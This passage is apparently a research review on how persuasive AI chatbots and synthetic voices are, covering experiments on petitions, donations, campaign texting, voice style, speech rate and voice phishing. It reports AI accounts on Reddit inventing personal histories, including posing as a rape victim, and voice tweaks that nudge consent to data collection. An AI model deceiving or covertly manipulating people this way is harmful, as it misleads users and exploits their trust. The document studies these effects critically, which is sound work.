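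Facts also seem to have less of an advantage when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Of the eight strategies compared, giving information about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures. It still raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did, and who may have needed only a push to act rather than more reasons to agree.

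An experiment with real money fits the information view better. In the last of the contests with human experts, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who first talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023 gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' effect. The agent had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which differ from general information about a cause. But the experiment didn't test an agent without those facts or one limited to human speed, so it can't show that the facts caused the larger donations. Donors also rated the agent well above the canvassers for helping them plan how to act. About four and a half months later, neither the agent nor the canvassers had a detectable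 effect on a new donation.

Earlier research did not find that language models were more persuasive than people, despite their apparent advantage in supplying information. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference, with an estimated advantage for AI of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09). The individual results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent. The search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single message, often of under 200 words. An agent has little chance to supply more information than a person when both write one short text, just as the slowed agent had little chance against the debaters. The meta-analysis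 is a good reason to doubt that language models are inherently better persuaders than people, but it is weaker evidence about long conversations with current models.

### Why text experiments cannot rule out an effect of voice

These experiments can show that an agent doesn't need a voice to be persuasive. They can't show that voice is unimportant, because every agent was silent and there were no differences in voice to compare. Text sometimes appeals to researchers because it removes the voice. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, notes that a human persuader in an experiment might change their tone without meaning to, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of the message.

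The gain from a better voice could be about as large as the gain from more facts. In Van Zant and Berger's first three experiments, the persuading voice raised ratings by 0.16 to 0.35 on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 3 to 6 points out of 100. The instruction to use facts added 2.26 points in the *Science* study. The comparison is rough, because people probably change their minds about an unfamiliar TV more easily than about a political issue, but it gives no reason to assume that delivery is a minor factor.

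Speech could also reduce agents' advantage in quantity. The debaters took about 95 seconds to type 54 words. At 200 words a minute, a person could say more than 300 words in that time, about as many as the unrestricted agent put in a message. An agent speaking at an ordinary pace couldn't say much more, so its lead over a well-prepared person might be smaller on the phone than in a chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test spoken conversation, and they say people may be either more or less persuasive in speech than in writing.

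## The case that influence in everyday use is limited

People in persuasion experiments have agreed, usually for money, to spend several minutes with a chatbot. At home they can hang up, ignore the message or forget the conversation by the following week. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that language models change minds in experiments but argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes the case more strongly. Two weeks after the American midterm elections of November 2026, he looked for signs that AI had persuaded people in politics or on social media, and found almost none.

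Their argument treats three separate questions as one. These are whether people engage with an agent at all, whether the conversation influences them at the time, and whether the change lasts. The large text experiments mostly measure influence at the time of the conversation. An agent that sways people during a conversation can still have little influence overall if hardly anyone talks to it or if the effect soon fades.

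### Few people accept an invitation to talk

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured engagement directly by running an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote two or more, so fewer than 1% had anything like a conversation. But most people scroll past most advertisements, and the researchers didn't run a matching one that offered $1 to talk to a person, so the figure doesn't show that people were avoiding AI.

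Campaigns that text voters report similar numbers. Tadepalli, citing CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, describes one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters answered its chatbot and 10–20% of those stayed with it for an hour or more. That comes to two or three long conversations per thousand targeted voters. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, gave a higher response rate of 5–10%. He also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. The response rate and the conversation count are consistent if he counts only longer exchanges as conversations, since he said 10–20% of responders go on to ten or more texts.

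These rates probably reflect how people respond to campaign texts more than how they respond to AI. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first message, and the agent takes over when someone replies. Voters who ignore that message would also have ignored it if a volunteer were handling the replies. Low rates also matter less when a campaign can text many people cheaply. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, one group hired an AI texting company to message more than a million voters about a Wisconsin Supreme Court race. If 1% of a million people reply, the agent has 10,000 conversations.

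Chen and colleagues also estimated how much such conversations change people's views, in an experiment with 5,198 people. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later.

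| Stage | Rate | People, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| See the advertisement | – | 100,000 |
| Write two or more messages | 0.88% | 885 |
| Support the policy because of the conversation | 13 points | 115 |
| Still support it because of the conversation five weeks later | 5 points | 44 |

Most of the loss comes at the first stage. The figures in the last two rows may also be too high, because they are based on the assumption that people who answer an advertisement respond like paid participants. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that the paid participants seemed easier to persuade or more willing to engage.

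The best-known result from Chen and colleagues is poor evidence that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade people. They put the cost of a persuaded voter at $100 with a conventional video advertisement and $48 to $74 with a chatbot, and Simon cites nearly the same range as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become. But the comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect is assumed to survive in real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's experimental effect would survive. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest for the video, but assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

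Tadepalli's evidence from the elections is weaker than these field figures. He points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, and that polls in key races then underestimated Democrats by about four points. If AI messages had been changing minds, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. But an AI-generated advertisement isn't a conversation, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. An effect on 44 people in 100,000 would also be too small for any poll to detect. Still, the results make it unlikely that AI moved large numbers of voters towards the party that used it most.

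He also cites an OpenAI report on five covert influence operations that used the company's models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. This too is evidence about reach, since posts have little chance to persuade if almost nobody reads them.

### The penalty for campaigns that use AI

Even when people engage, they may think less of the organisation that sent the agent. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk about it. In the four versions of the description, the campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, and its aim was either to inform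 or to persuade.

The table gives the average change in people's ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | AI instead of a human (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
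| Intention to avoid the campaign in future | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

Using AI made every rating worse except willingness to take part, which showed no detectable difference in either country. The drop of 0.18 for persuasive outreach in the United States could also be due to chance. People objected to AI outreach about as strongly as to open persuasion, but apparently for a different reason. Persuasion mainly made them feel that someone was threatening their freedom to hold an opinion, while with AI they mainly objected that campaigns shouldn't operate this way.

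Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected the penalty for using AI to persuade people to exceed the sum of the separate penalties for persuasion and for AI use. They found no sign of this in the United States, and in the United Kingdom the two penalties partly overlapped. AI therefore tended to do the most damage when the campaign only wanted to inform people. A civic group that offers neutral information through a chatbot may lose more goodwill than a party whose attempts at persuasion already annoyed people.

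The unchanged willingness to take part counts against the view that people will refuse to talk to machines. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that willingness had little room to fall because few people wanted to discuss a cherished issue with an opponent anyway. That explanation isn't very convincing, because average willingness was close to the middle of the scale (3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in the United Kingdom), and persuasive intent did lower it among British participants. British people who usually avoid political conversations reacted relatively well to the chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with software is less uncomfortable.

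The experiment measured reactions to a description, so it can't show what people do when a real agent contacts them. All the campaigns also opposed the participant's own view, and people may be more forgiving of an agent from their own side. Even so, ordinary persuasion experiments don't measure the penalty, and a campaign that wins an argument could still lose some of the trust it needs for the next one.

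### People who are already listening

Most of the evidence for limited influence concerns agents that approach people uninvited. A customer who asks a shop's voice agent for headphones has already given it her attention and wants a recommendation. Some people also bring political questions to chatbots unprompted, and NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 such questions a week, from research for a Democratic-aligned firm. The low response to campaign texts has little bearing on how these conversations turn out.

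*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a live test in which researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users ask others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of real users did. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote for similar posts, the model reached only about the 78th percentile. The first figure counts changed minds and the second reflects ratings of quality, so they don't prove that the model was more persuasive outside the laboratory. The accounts also invented personal histories, including one of being a rape victim, and some of their success may have come from those lies. Linch still concludes that current systems are probably less persuasive in the world than the typical professional, and gives more weight to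 their small visible impact than to the experiments.

People may also resist an agent less than they would resist a person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI chatbot, and others believed it was another participant. A language model wrote the replies for both groups, following instructions to argue against whatever the participant thought. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

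Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. When another person disagrees with them, people want to defend their view and change that person's mind. This urge is weaker with an AI, so they spend less effort thinking of objections.

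Chen and colleagues found no such advantage. In their immigration experiment, the chatbot told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was human, and the difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale. The margin of error is about 0.065 points either way, less than a fifth of the chatbot's total effect of 0.363. Both results could be right for their topics, because few people have a settled position on morning exercise, while many have heard the arguments about immigration and have objections ready. Some participants may also have guessed that the "human" was a chatbot, which would have hidden a difference. If the topic explains why the results differ, reduced arguing matters more for shopping and travel advice than for politics.

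This finding is compatible with the AI penalty. A person can disapprove of a company for using an agent, decide that arguing with the agent is pointless, and then accept its suggestion.

### Fraudulent calls

Fraud is the clearest sign that an unwelcome call can sometimes change a costly decision. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) presented 4,100 American adults with recordings or transcripts of scam calls, some with synthetic voices and some with human ones. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of participants said they would comply. In the worst category, where the caller claims to be a relative in distress, up to 36% said they would or might comply. Participants judged the best synthetic voices about as persuasive as human callers.

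These figures come from survey answers, and no participant lost money. They could be too high, because participants heard or read the whole call, while many people would hang up in the first few seconds. They could also be too low, because study participants are calm, while the target of a real call may be frightened for a grandchild. Americans told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that they lost $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024. That total includes scams by text, email and website as well as by phone, and doesn't separate synthetic voices from human callers, so it doesn't show how much of the loss involved AI.

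Heiding and colleagues think the main danger is that AI lowers the cost of fraud. They estimate that phone fraud loses money when callers are paid American wages, but that several AI systems could make it profitable. They don't think today's agents need superhuman skill at persuasion for this. Suppose an automated system calls a million people, 1% stay on the line, and 1% of those pay. The calls would defraud 100 people, even though 99.99% of those called would pay nothing. Simon and Tadepalli can therefore be right about the average person even if a few people suffer serious harm.

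### How long the effect lasts

In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, a little over half of the chatbot's effect on an index of three policy questions remained after five weeks (0.206 points, down from 0.363). The effect of the teacher's video faded at almost the same rate, from 0.349 to 0.196, so forgetting limits persuasion generally.

Some changes last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo discuss conspiracy theories with 2,190 people who believed them. It presented evidence against each person's own theory, and belief fell by about 20%. Linch notes that the reduction was still there two months later. Conspiracy beliefs are notoriously hard to change, so this result counts against Tadepalli's suggestion that experiments work because volunteers don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The lasting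 reduction also fits the elaboration likelihood model, which says that attitudes last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments.

How much forgetting matters depends on the decision. A charity that wants regular donations needs the effect to last, but a shop needs it to last only until the customer pays.

Each of these experiments tested a single conversation, but many people talk to the same agent every day. In 2025, MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial of repeated use. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. At first, people in the voice groups seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. These advantages shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. In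 every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have used it more.

The trial did not measure persuasion. The researchers didn't give the chatbot a product or opinion to promote, or record whether anyone followed its advice. A person can depend on a chatbot for company and still ignore its recommendations. But someone who talks to an agent daily is already engaged with it, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. To test that, researchers would need to give an agent something to recommend, vary its voice, and track people's choices over weeks of ordinary use.

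## Does changing only the delivery change what people choose?

Three experiments with synthetic voices have tested whether delivery changes people's decisions. Two found that it did, but the voices they compared differed in several ways at once, and in one of them the researchers also adjusted the words. In the third, the researchers changed only the speed of a single word. They did not find the effect they had predicted, although a later analysis of the same data suggested a different one.

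### Meals described by an older or a newer voice

In *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024) tested whether a meal appeals to people more when a more natural voice describes it. The voices differed much more than the two expressive voices in the flight-booking experiment, which Dubiel had also led. All three were male and American, but two were neural and the other, Amazon's Joey, was an older kind that joins fragments of recorded speech. Fifty listeners rated the voices from 1 to 5 and scored both neural voices higher than Joey on every measure.

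| Voice | Words per minute | Average pitch | Easy to understand | Enjoyable | Suited to meal ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 93 Hz | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| First neural | 150 | 122 Hz | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Second neural | 180 | 133 Hz | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Another 101 people chose the more appealing meal from each of four pairs, such as grilled chicken with quinoa or grilled cod with wild rice. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, and the researchers matched each pair for diet and apparent healthiness. For 73 participants, the older voice described one meal in each pair and a neural voice described the other. Some heard the neural voice describe the first meal and others heard it describe the second, so a general preference for chicken over cod could not produce the result. The other 28 heard the older voice describe both meals.

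The 73 people who heard two voices tended to choose the meals that the neural voice described. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time (p = .033). The effect size, Cramér's V, was 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one), which Dubiel and colleagues call small to medium. A designer can't work out from it how many more people would choose the promoted meal.

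The result is weaker than it looks from the p-value, because the test seems to count every participant twice. The test's sample size is 146, twice the number of participants (73). Dubiel and colleagues appear to have grouped people by how many neural-voice meals they chose, from none to four, and then grouped the same people by how many older-voice meals they chose. They compared the two distributions as if they came from different people. But anyone who chose three neural-voice meals must have chosen one older-voice meal, so the second count adds no information.

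If that is what happened, the test statistic of 10.5 is twice as large as it should be. Counting each person once would give 5.3 and a p-value of about .07, above the usual threshold of .05. Cramér's V would still be 0.27, because it depends on the ratio of the statistic to the sample size, and both would be halved. But with only 73 people, V would average about 0.15 even if the voices made no difference. A simpler test of whether people chose the neural-voice meals more than half the time might still find an effect. The experiment therefore gives some, but not strong, evidence that the voice mattered.

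Even if the effect is real, it may depend on hearing the two voices one after the other. A flat, slow voice probably sounds worse straight after a lively one. Most shops' agents use the same voice for every product, so their customers never hear that contrast. The result is more relevant to services that combine several agents, or to a company that switches to a less pleasant voice when people want to cancel a subscription, which Dubiel and colleagues raise as a possibility.

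The experiment also can't show which quality of the neural voices made the difference. They read a ten-word description in about three and a half to four seconds, compared with about six for the older voice, and were higher and more varied in pitch. Dubiel and colleagues acknowledge that the older voice's slow pace may have made the meals harder to take in and remember. Later evidence makes speed a plausible explanation. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners who compared pairs of synthetic voices more often preferred the faster one, and the one with fewer pauses between clauses. But that study measured which agent people would rather talk to, and the voices differed in other ways. In the meal experiment, the second neural voice was 20% faster than the first but had no detectable advantage. Fewer than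 40 people heard each neural voice, however, so the comparison could easily have missed an advantage.

More natural voices do not always make a better impression. In *A New Uncanny Valley?*, Do, McMahan and Wisniewski (2022) tested a virtual human with 79 people, using human speech, an older synthetic voice or a neural one. Compared with human speech, the neural voice lowered both men's and women's trust in the character, while the older synthetic voice lowered only men's. Dubiel and colleagues summarise this as greater trust in the older voice, which goes a little further than the result Do and colleagues emphasise, a comparison of each synthetic voice with human speech. In *Voice and Choice*, Maxim, Cooks and colleagues (2025) point out that the neural and human voices also differed in pitch by 79%, so the method of synthesis may not explain the lower trust.

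### Five styles of voice

Zhang and colleagues found the largest effects. Their 36 participants were young Mandarin speakers, with an average age of 22.6, recruited through personal contacts. Each participant used a mock shopping site and a question-answering service, both with a female synthetic voice. The voice was neutral or had one of five styles (authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain), at normal or exaggerated strength. Participants chose a product or an answer in some tasks, and in others rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to buy something or how much they trusted what they heard.

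When the neutral voice promoted a product, 2.9% of people chose it. With the authoritative voice, the share rose to 35.3% at normal strength and 61.7% when exaggerated. Zhang and colleagues report the 58.8-point gain from the neutral to the exaggerated voice as a 2,027.6% increase. The three percentages match 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34, so that increase is measured from a single choice.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Even with only 34 choices for each voice, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38 to 73 points. The 2.9% is more puzzling, because with two or three equally attractive products, between a third and a half of people should have picked the promoted one. Perhaps that product was unusually unappealing, or something other than the tone put people off in the neutral version.

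The other tasks also suggest that the neutral voice was an unreliable baseline. Zhang and colleagues report a separate neutral result for each style they tested. In the question-answering task, 22.7% of people who heard the neutral voice chose the promoted answer in the authoritative comparison, 27.2% in the emotional one and 34.8% in the friendly one. Average intention to buy after hearing the neutral voice ranged from 2.88 to 3.50, a spread of 0.62, while the largest gain from any style was 0.64. Differences between products, or between the people who heard them, could therefore be about as large as the effects of some styles.

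The researchers also made what they describe as minimal changes to the texts to suit the voices, because a mismatch between tone and content can sound strange. But even a small change in wording could matter, and people who heard an authoritative voice may also have heard a more authoritative sentence. The experiment shows that style and slightly altered text together can have a large effect, but not how much of that effect came from delivery.

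The names of the styles did not reliably describe how the voices sounded. The exaggerated authoritative voice was about 11% lower in pitch and 15% slower than the neutral one, as its name suggests. But the ordinary friendly voice, which was meant to be higher in pitch than the neutral one, had almost the same pitch and pace as the exaggerated authoritative voice. Those two differed more in timbre, and the authoritative voice was rougher. Lowering an agent's pitch and slowing its speech would therefore not necessarily reproduce the authoritative style or its effect.

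Several styles did harm in at least one task.

| Style | What people rated, from 1 to 7 | Neutral voice | Styled voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Intention to buy | 3.12 | 3.76 |
| Urgent | Intention to buy | 3.50 | 3.74, or 3.24 when exaggerated |
| Urgent | Trust in a false claim | 4.78 | 3.85 |
| Friendly | Trust in a false claim | 4.91 | 4.42 |
| Emotional | Credibility of a review | 4.41 | 3.47 |
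| Uncertain | Trust in a shop that discouraged returns or bad reviews | 3.23 | 2.88 |

The emotional voice helped to sell products but made a review less believable. Participants said it made the information seem less objective, and that the friendly voice sounded too casual for a factual question. When exaggerated, the emotional voice lost most of its sales advantage, and the urgent voice did worse than the neutral one. One participant said the urgency made them want to act at first, but then made them resist. Twenty of the 36 participants strongly disliked voices that created false urgency.

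Zhang and colleagues intended the urgent voice to be louder than usual, but they measured the exaggerated version at 6.5 decibels quieter than the neutral voice, less than half its amplitude. If people heard that version, trust may have dropped from 4.78 to 3.85 because the voice was faint or hard to follow.

These results suggest that giving an agent a stronger tone does not always make it more persuasive. Listeners seem to judge whether a voice suits the situation, and a style that works in a shop can fail when the agent is answering a factual question. A company that could test many versions on its customers might still find the ones that persuade them.

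### One word spoken faster

Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, isolated the effect of delivery far better. In their second study, 594 British adults listened to an imaginary fitness app ask for permission to use their data. The request lasted about 18 seconds and ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept". One group heard both options at normal speed, another heard "Decline" 20% faster, and a third heard "Accept" 20% faster. The speaker, the words and their order stayed the same. People then clicked a button to accept or decline.

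The researchers also varied how intrusive the app's request for data was. The least intrusive request was for the person's fitness goals and gender, which the app would delete after the conversation. The medium one added the person's weight, and the company would keep the data for six months, share it with other European companies and use it to send special offers. The most intrusive one was for medical history, which the company could keep for ten years, share worldwide and use for almost anything.

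Before collecting data, Leschanowsky and colleagues recorded a prediction that people would favour whichever option they heard at normal speed, because that word would last longer and stand out. Speeding up "Decline" should therefore raise acceptance, and speeding up "Accept" should lower it.

| Request | Both words at normal speed | "Decline" faster | "Accept" faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low intrusiveness | 87.3% accepted | 89.2% | 93.8% |
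| Medium intrusiveness | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% |
| High intrusiveness | 25.0% | 31.8% | 23.3% |

Contrary to the prediction, acceptance did not differ significantly between the groups for any of the three requests (p = .380, .193 and .594). For the low and medium requests, acceptance was highest when "Accept" was faster, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The content of the request mattered much more than its delivery. At normal speed, acceptance fell by 62 points between the least and the most intrusive request.

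The lack of significant differences doesn't prove that speed had no effect. About 64 people heard each version of the medium request, and comparing two groups that size would reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more. An effect of five or ten points, which would matter to a company with millions of users, could easily have gone unnoticed.

After seeing that acceptance was generally higher in both altered groups, Leschanowsky and colleagues merged them and compared them with the people who heard both words at normal speed. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for hearing an altered word was 0.401 (p = .047), which corresponds to 1.49 times the odds of accepting (e^0.401).

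At normal speed, 39.7% of people accepted the medium request. An odds ratio of 1.49 would raise that to about 50%. If the merged result is right, speeding up either word would persuade about ten more people in every hundred to hand over their data, twice the five-point gain in Van Zant and Berger's choice experiment. But the confidence interval is wide, with odds ratios from just above 1 to about 2.2, which would put acceptance anywhere from 40% to 59%.

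The calculation also assumes the same odds ratio for every request. For the most intrusive request, this implies that acceptance would rise from 25% to 33%, but it averaged only about 28% in the two altered groups. Much of the apparent effect therefore comes from the medium request, particularly from the group that heard "Accept" faster, which behaved contrary to the original prediction.

The merged result should be treated as a new hypothesis to test, because the researchers chose the analysis after looking at the data. When participants can reasonably be grouped in several ways, it isn't hard to get a p-value just below .05 by chance. Correcting for even two possible analyses would raise this result's p-value from .047 to .094. A later version of the model also adjusted for participants' interest in technology and how rationally they said they made decisions. It gave an odds ratio of 1.56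 (p = .036), but it still used the merged groups, so the problem remains.

Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that hearing two options at the same speed prompts people to think, while hearing them at different speeds leads people to accept out of habit. People who liked trying new technology did accept more often, which fits the idea that accepting becomes automatic with practice. But the researchers did not measure how long or how carefully people thought, and they offered this explanation, with caution, only after the first one had failed. A proper test of the merged result would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 39.7% to 50%.

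### Later tests of the same idea

None of the three experiments appears to have been directly replicated by December 2026. In the closest later test, Maxim and colleagues changed the delivery of a health message and kept the words the same. They recruited 313 Black American adults aged 45 to 75 who were overdue for colorectal cancer screening, and analysed answers from 298. A virtual health assistant spent about six and a half minutes explaining why screening matters and how to use a home test.

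Some participants heard a human recording. Others heard a neural voice that the researchers had picked from 37 candidates because it best matched the human's pitch, pace and pitch variation. A third group heard the same neural voice after the researchers used markup tags to make it sound more confident. They sped it up by 10%, lowered its pitch by 20% (almost four semitones) and added a falling intonation.

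The confident version raised the information's average accuracy rating from 4.05 to 4.19 out of five, a small but statistically significant gain. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they wanted to be screened (p = .079), or in whether they planned to discuss screening (p = .937) or the home test (p = .645) with their doctor. The matched neural voice and the human recording were statistically equivalent on all three questions, within a margin of 0.2 points.

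Maxim and colleagues did not run the same equivalence test on the confident version, so they may have missed a small effect. Their result still weakens the case for a general confidence effect. The change in pitch was about four times as large as in Van Zant and Berger's speakers, and listeners believed the information a little more, but they showed no sign of being more willing to act on it. A screening test also requires more effort and thought than choosing a meal, and in Petty and Cacioppo's model, people who think harder about a decision rely less on shortcuts such as a speaker's tone.

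The effects on decisions were smaller in the experiments that controlled delivery more tightly. The 59-point rise came from an experiment that used an exaggerated style and also adjusted the texts. Speeding up one word changed decisions by perhaps ten points, or not at all, and a carefully altered health assistant produced no detectable change in intentions. This pattern suggests that differences other than delivery inflated the largest result, but it is not conclusive, because the tightly controlled changes were also subtler and the decisions were different. An experiment with a strong style and identical words would help separate these explanations.

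### What people noticed

A voice that influences people without their knowledge is harder to resist than an obvious sales pitch, and it raises a more serious moral question. Dubiel and colleagues report that participants seemed unaware of how much the voice had influenced them. Their evidence is a questionnaire in which participants, after choosing their meals, rated seven possible influences from 1 to 5. "The way in which the assistant presented the options" had the lowest average rank, with an average score of 2.95. Ingredients, familiarity and past experience ranked clearly higher, while health, novelty and an interesting combination of ingredients did not differ from it reliably.

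Those participants must have noticed the difference between the voices, since one spoke at 100 words a minute in a flat tone and the other was much livelier and at least 50% faster. The low rating reflects how much people thought the voice mattered, and someone can hear a difference clearly and still consider it unimportant. People who heard two voices also gave presentation more weight than people who heard only one (p = .017), which suggests that they noticed the contrast. The groups were unequal in size, and Dubiel and colleagues treat that comparison with caution.

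People who give a low rating to a voice's influence on their choice may be right. Suppose a voice raises the share of people who choose an option from 40% to 50%. As few as one person in ten may have changed their decision, and the other nine would be right to say the voice made no difference, so the average rating would be low even if everyone understood their own reasons perfectly. To show that people were unaware of the influence, researchers would need to find low ratings among those whose choices the voice changed, and they can't identify those people from a single choice.

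The wording of the question adds to the uncertainty. Dubiel and colleagues concede that "presentation" could refer to the voice, the description or the order of the meals. They also suggest that people who have to explain a choice of food give familiar reasons, such as liking the ingredients. This would lead them to give the voice low ratings whether or not they had noticed its influence at the time.

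Leschanowsky and colleagues asked more specifically how important the speed of the words "Accept" and "Decline" was. The average rating was 3.16 out of seven, and it did not differ detectably between people who had heard an altered word and people who had heard nothing unusual. Those who had heard an altered word did not regret their decisions more, either. These results are consistent with most people missing the change, but also with people hearing it and dismissing it, or with the change having no effect for them to notice.

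An earlier listening test shows only that people could detect the change under favourable conditions. The researchers had 26 colleagues compare altered and unaltered versions of the final sentence and decide which one matched a reference recording. With "Accept" 10% faster, 44% were undecided, so the researchers chose 20% for the main experiment. Even at 20%, listeners had more trouble with "Decline" than with an extremely slow version that everyone recognised. Participants in the main experiment had no reference recording and were listening to a request about their personal data, so they were probably less likely to hear the difference.

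Zhang and colleagues' participants noticed a lot about the voices they heard. After the experiment, they identified the style of a voice correctly 76.1% of the time, although they were worse at judging its strength. In interviews, between 14 and 22 of the 36, depending on the task, said the voice had been important. One said, "Tone dominates over content; it drives purchase decisions." The interviewers had asked about the voices, which would have encouraged such answers.

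Participants apparently weren't suspicious, since those who heard the voice change took it for a normal feature of voice shopping or news reports. Their stated preferences also didn't match all of their choices. In the shopping tasks, most said they liked passionate, enthusiastic voices, yet the authoritative voice produced the biggest rise in product choices. They may have misjudged what influenced them, or the adjusted texts may have contributed to the rise.

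People can recognise a tone without recognising an attempt to persuade them, and they can recognise both without knowing how they would have chosen with another voice. To separate the two kinds of recognition, researchers could ask people straight after a decision, before mentioning persuasion, whether anything about the voice had changed and why. They could then compare how strongly the voice influenced people who noticed and people who didn't. Noticing quite possibly offers little protection. Van Zant and Berger's listeners recognised the attempt to persuade them and still followed the speaker more often, and Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that the styles stopped working as participants got better at recognising them.

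## Does speaking persuade more than writing?

Experiments disagree about whether speech is more persuasive than text. Speech was more persuasive when people made a quick choice after a short recommendation. It was no more persuasive than text when the agent presented a recipe full of branded ingredients, and it was less persuasive for some requests for personal data. Even when the wording is identical, the two formats let people do different things with it. In a shop's chat window, a customer can reread the price, skip a paragraph or compare two pairs of headphones side by side. On the phone, she hears each sentence once, at the agent's pace.

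### Short recommendations

The best evidence that speech persuades more than writing comes from a Stanford paper, *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2019). In one experiment, 396 people chose among three products after hearing or reading a recommendation for one of them. Listeners followed the recommendation more often, whether the voice was human or automated. Another 724 people received a recommendation as audio, in type or in handwriting. The handwritten notes gave a stronger impression of a human recommender, but people followed the audio more.

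In a further experiment, 778 participants made a choice with a real consequence. They heard an automated voice or read a text recommending one of two word games, then picked a game and had to play it. Listeners again followed the recommendation more often than readers. The difference was similar whether the recommendation came from one person or reflected a majority opinion.

It's hard to tell how many more people followed the recommendation when they heard it, because Mariadassou and colleagues give the result as a regression coefficient of 0.382. If they coded reading as 0 and listening as 1, the odds ratio is 1.47 (e^0.382). This means that if half of the readers followed the recommendation, about 59% of the listeners did. But analysts often code the two conditions as −1 and 1, which doubles the gap between them. The odds ratio would then be 2.15 (e^0.764) and, on the same assumption about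 readers, the share of listeners would be about 68%. The reported standard error of 0.073 fits this second coding if each person made one choice. However, Reese (2023), in *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen*, an article for Stanford's business school, describes the effect across the whole project as small but consistent.

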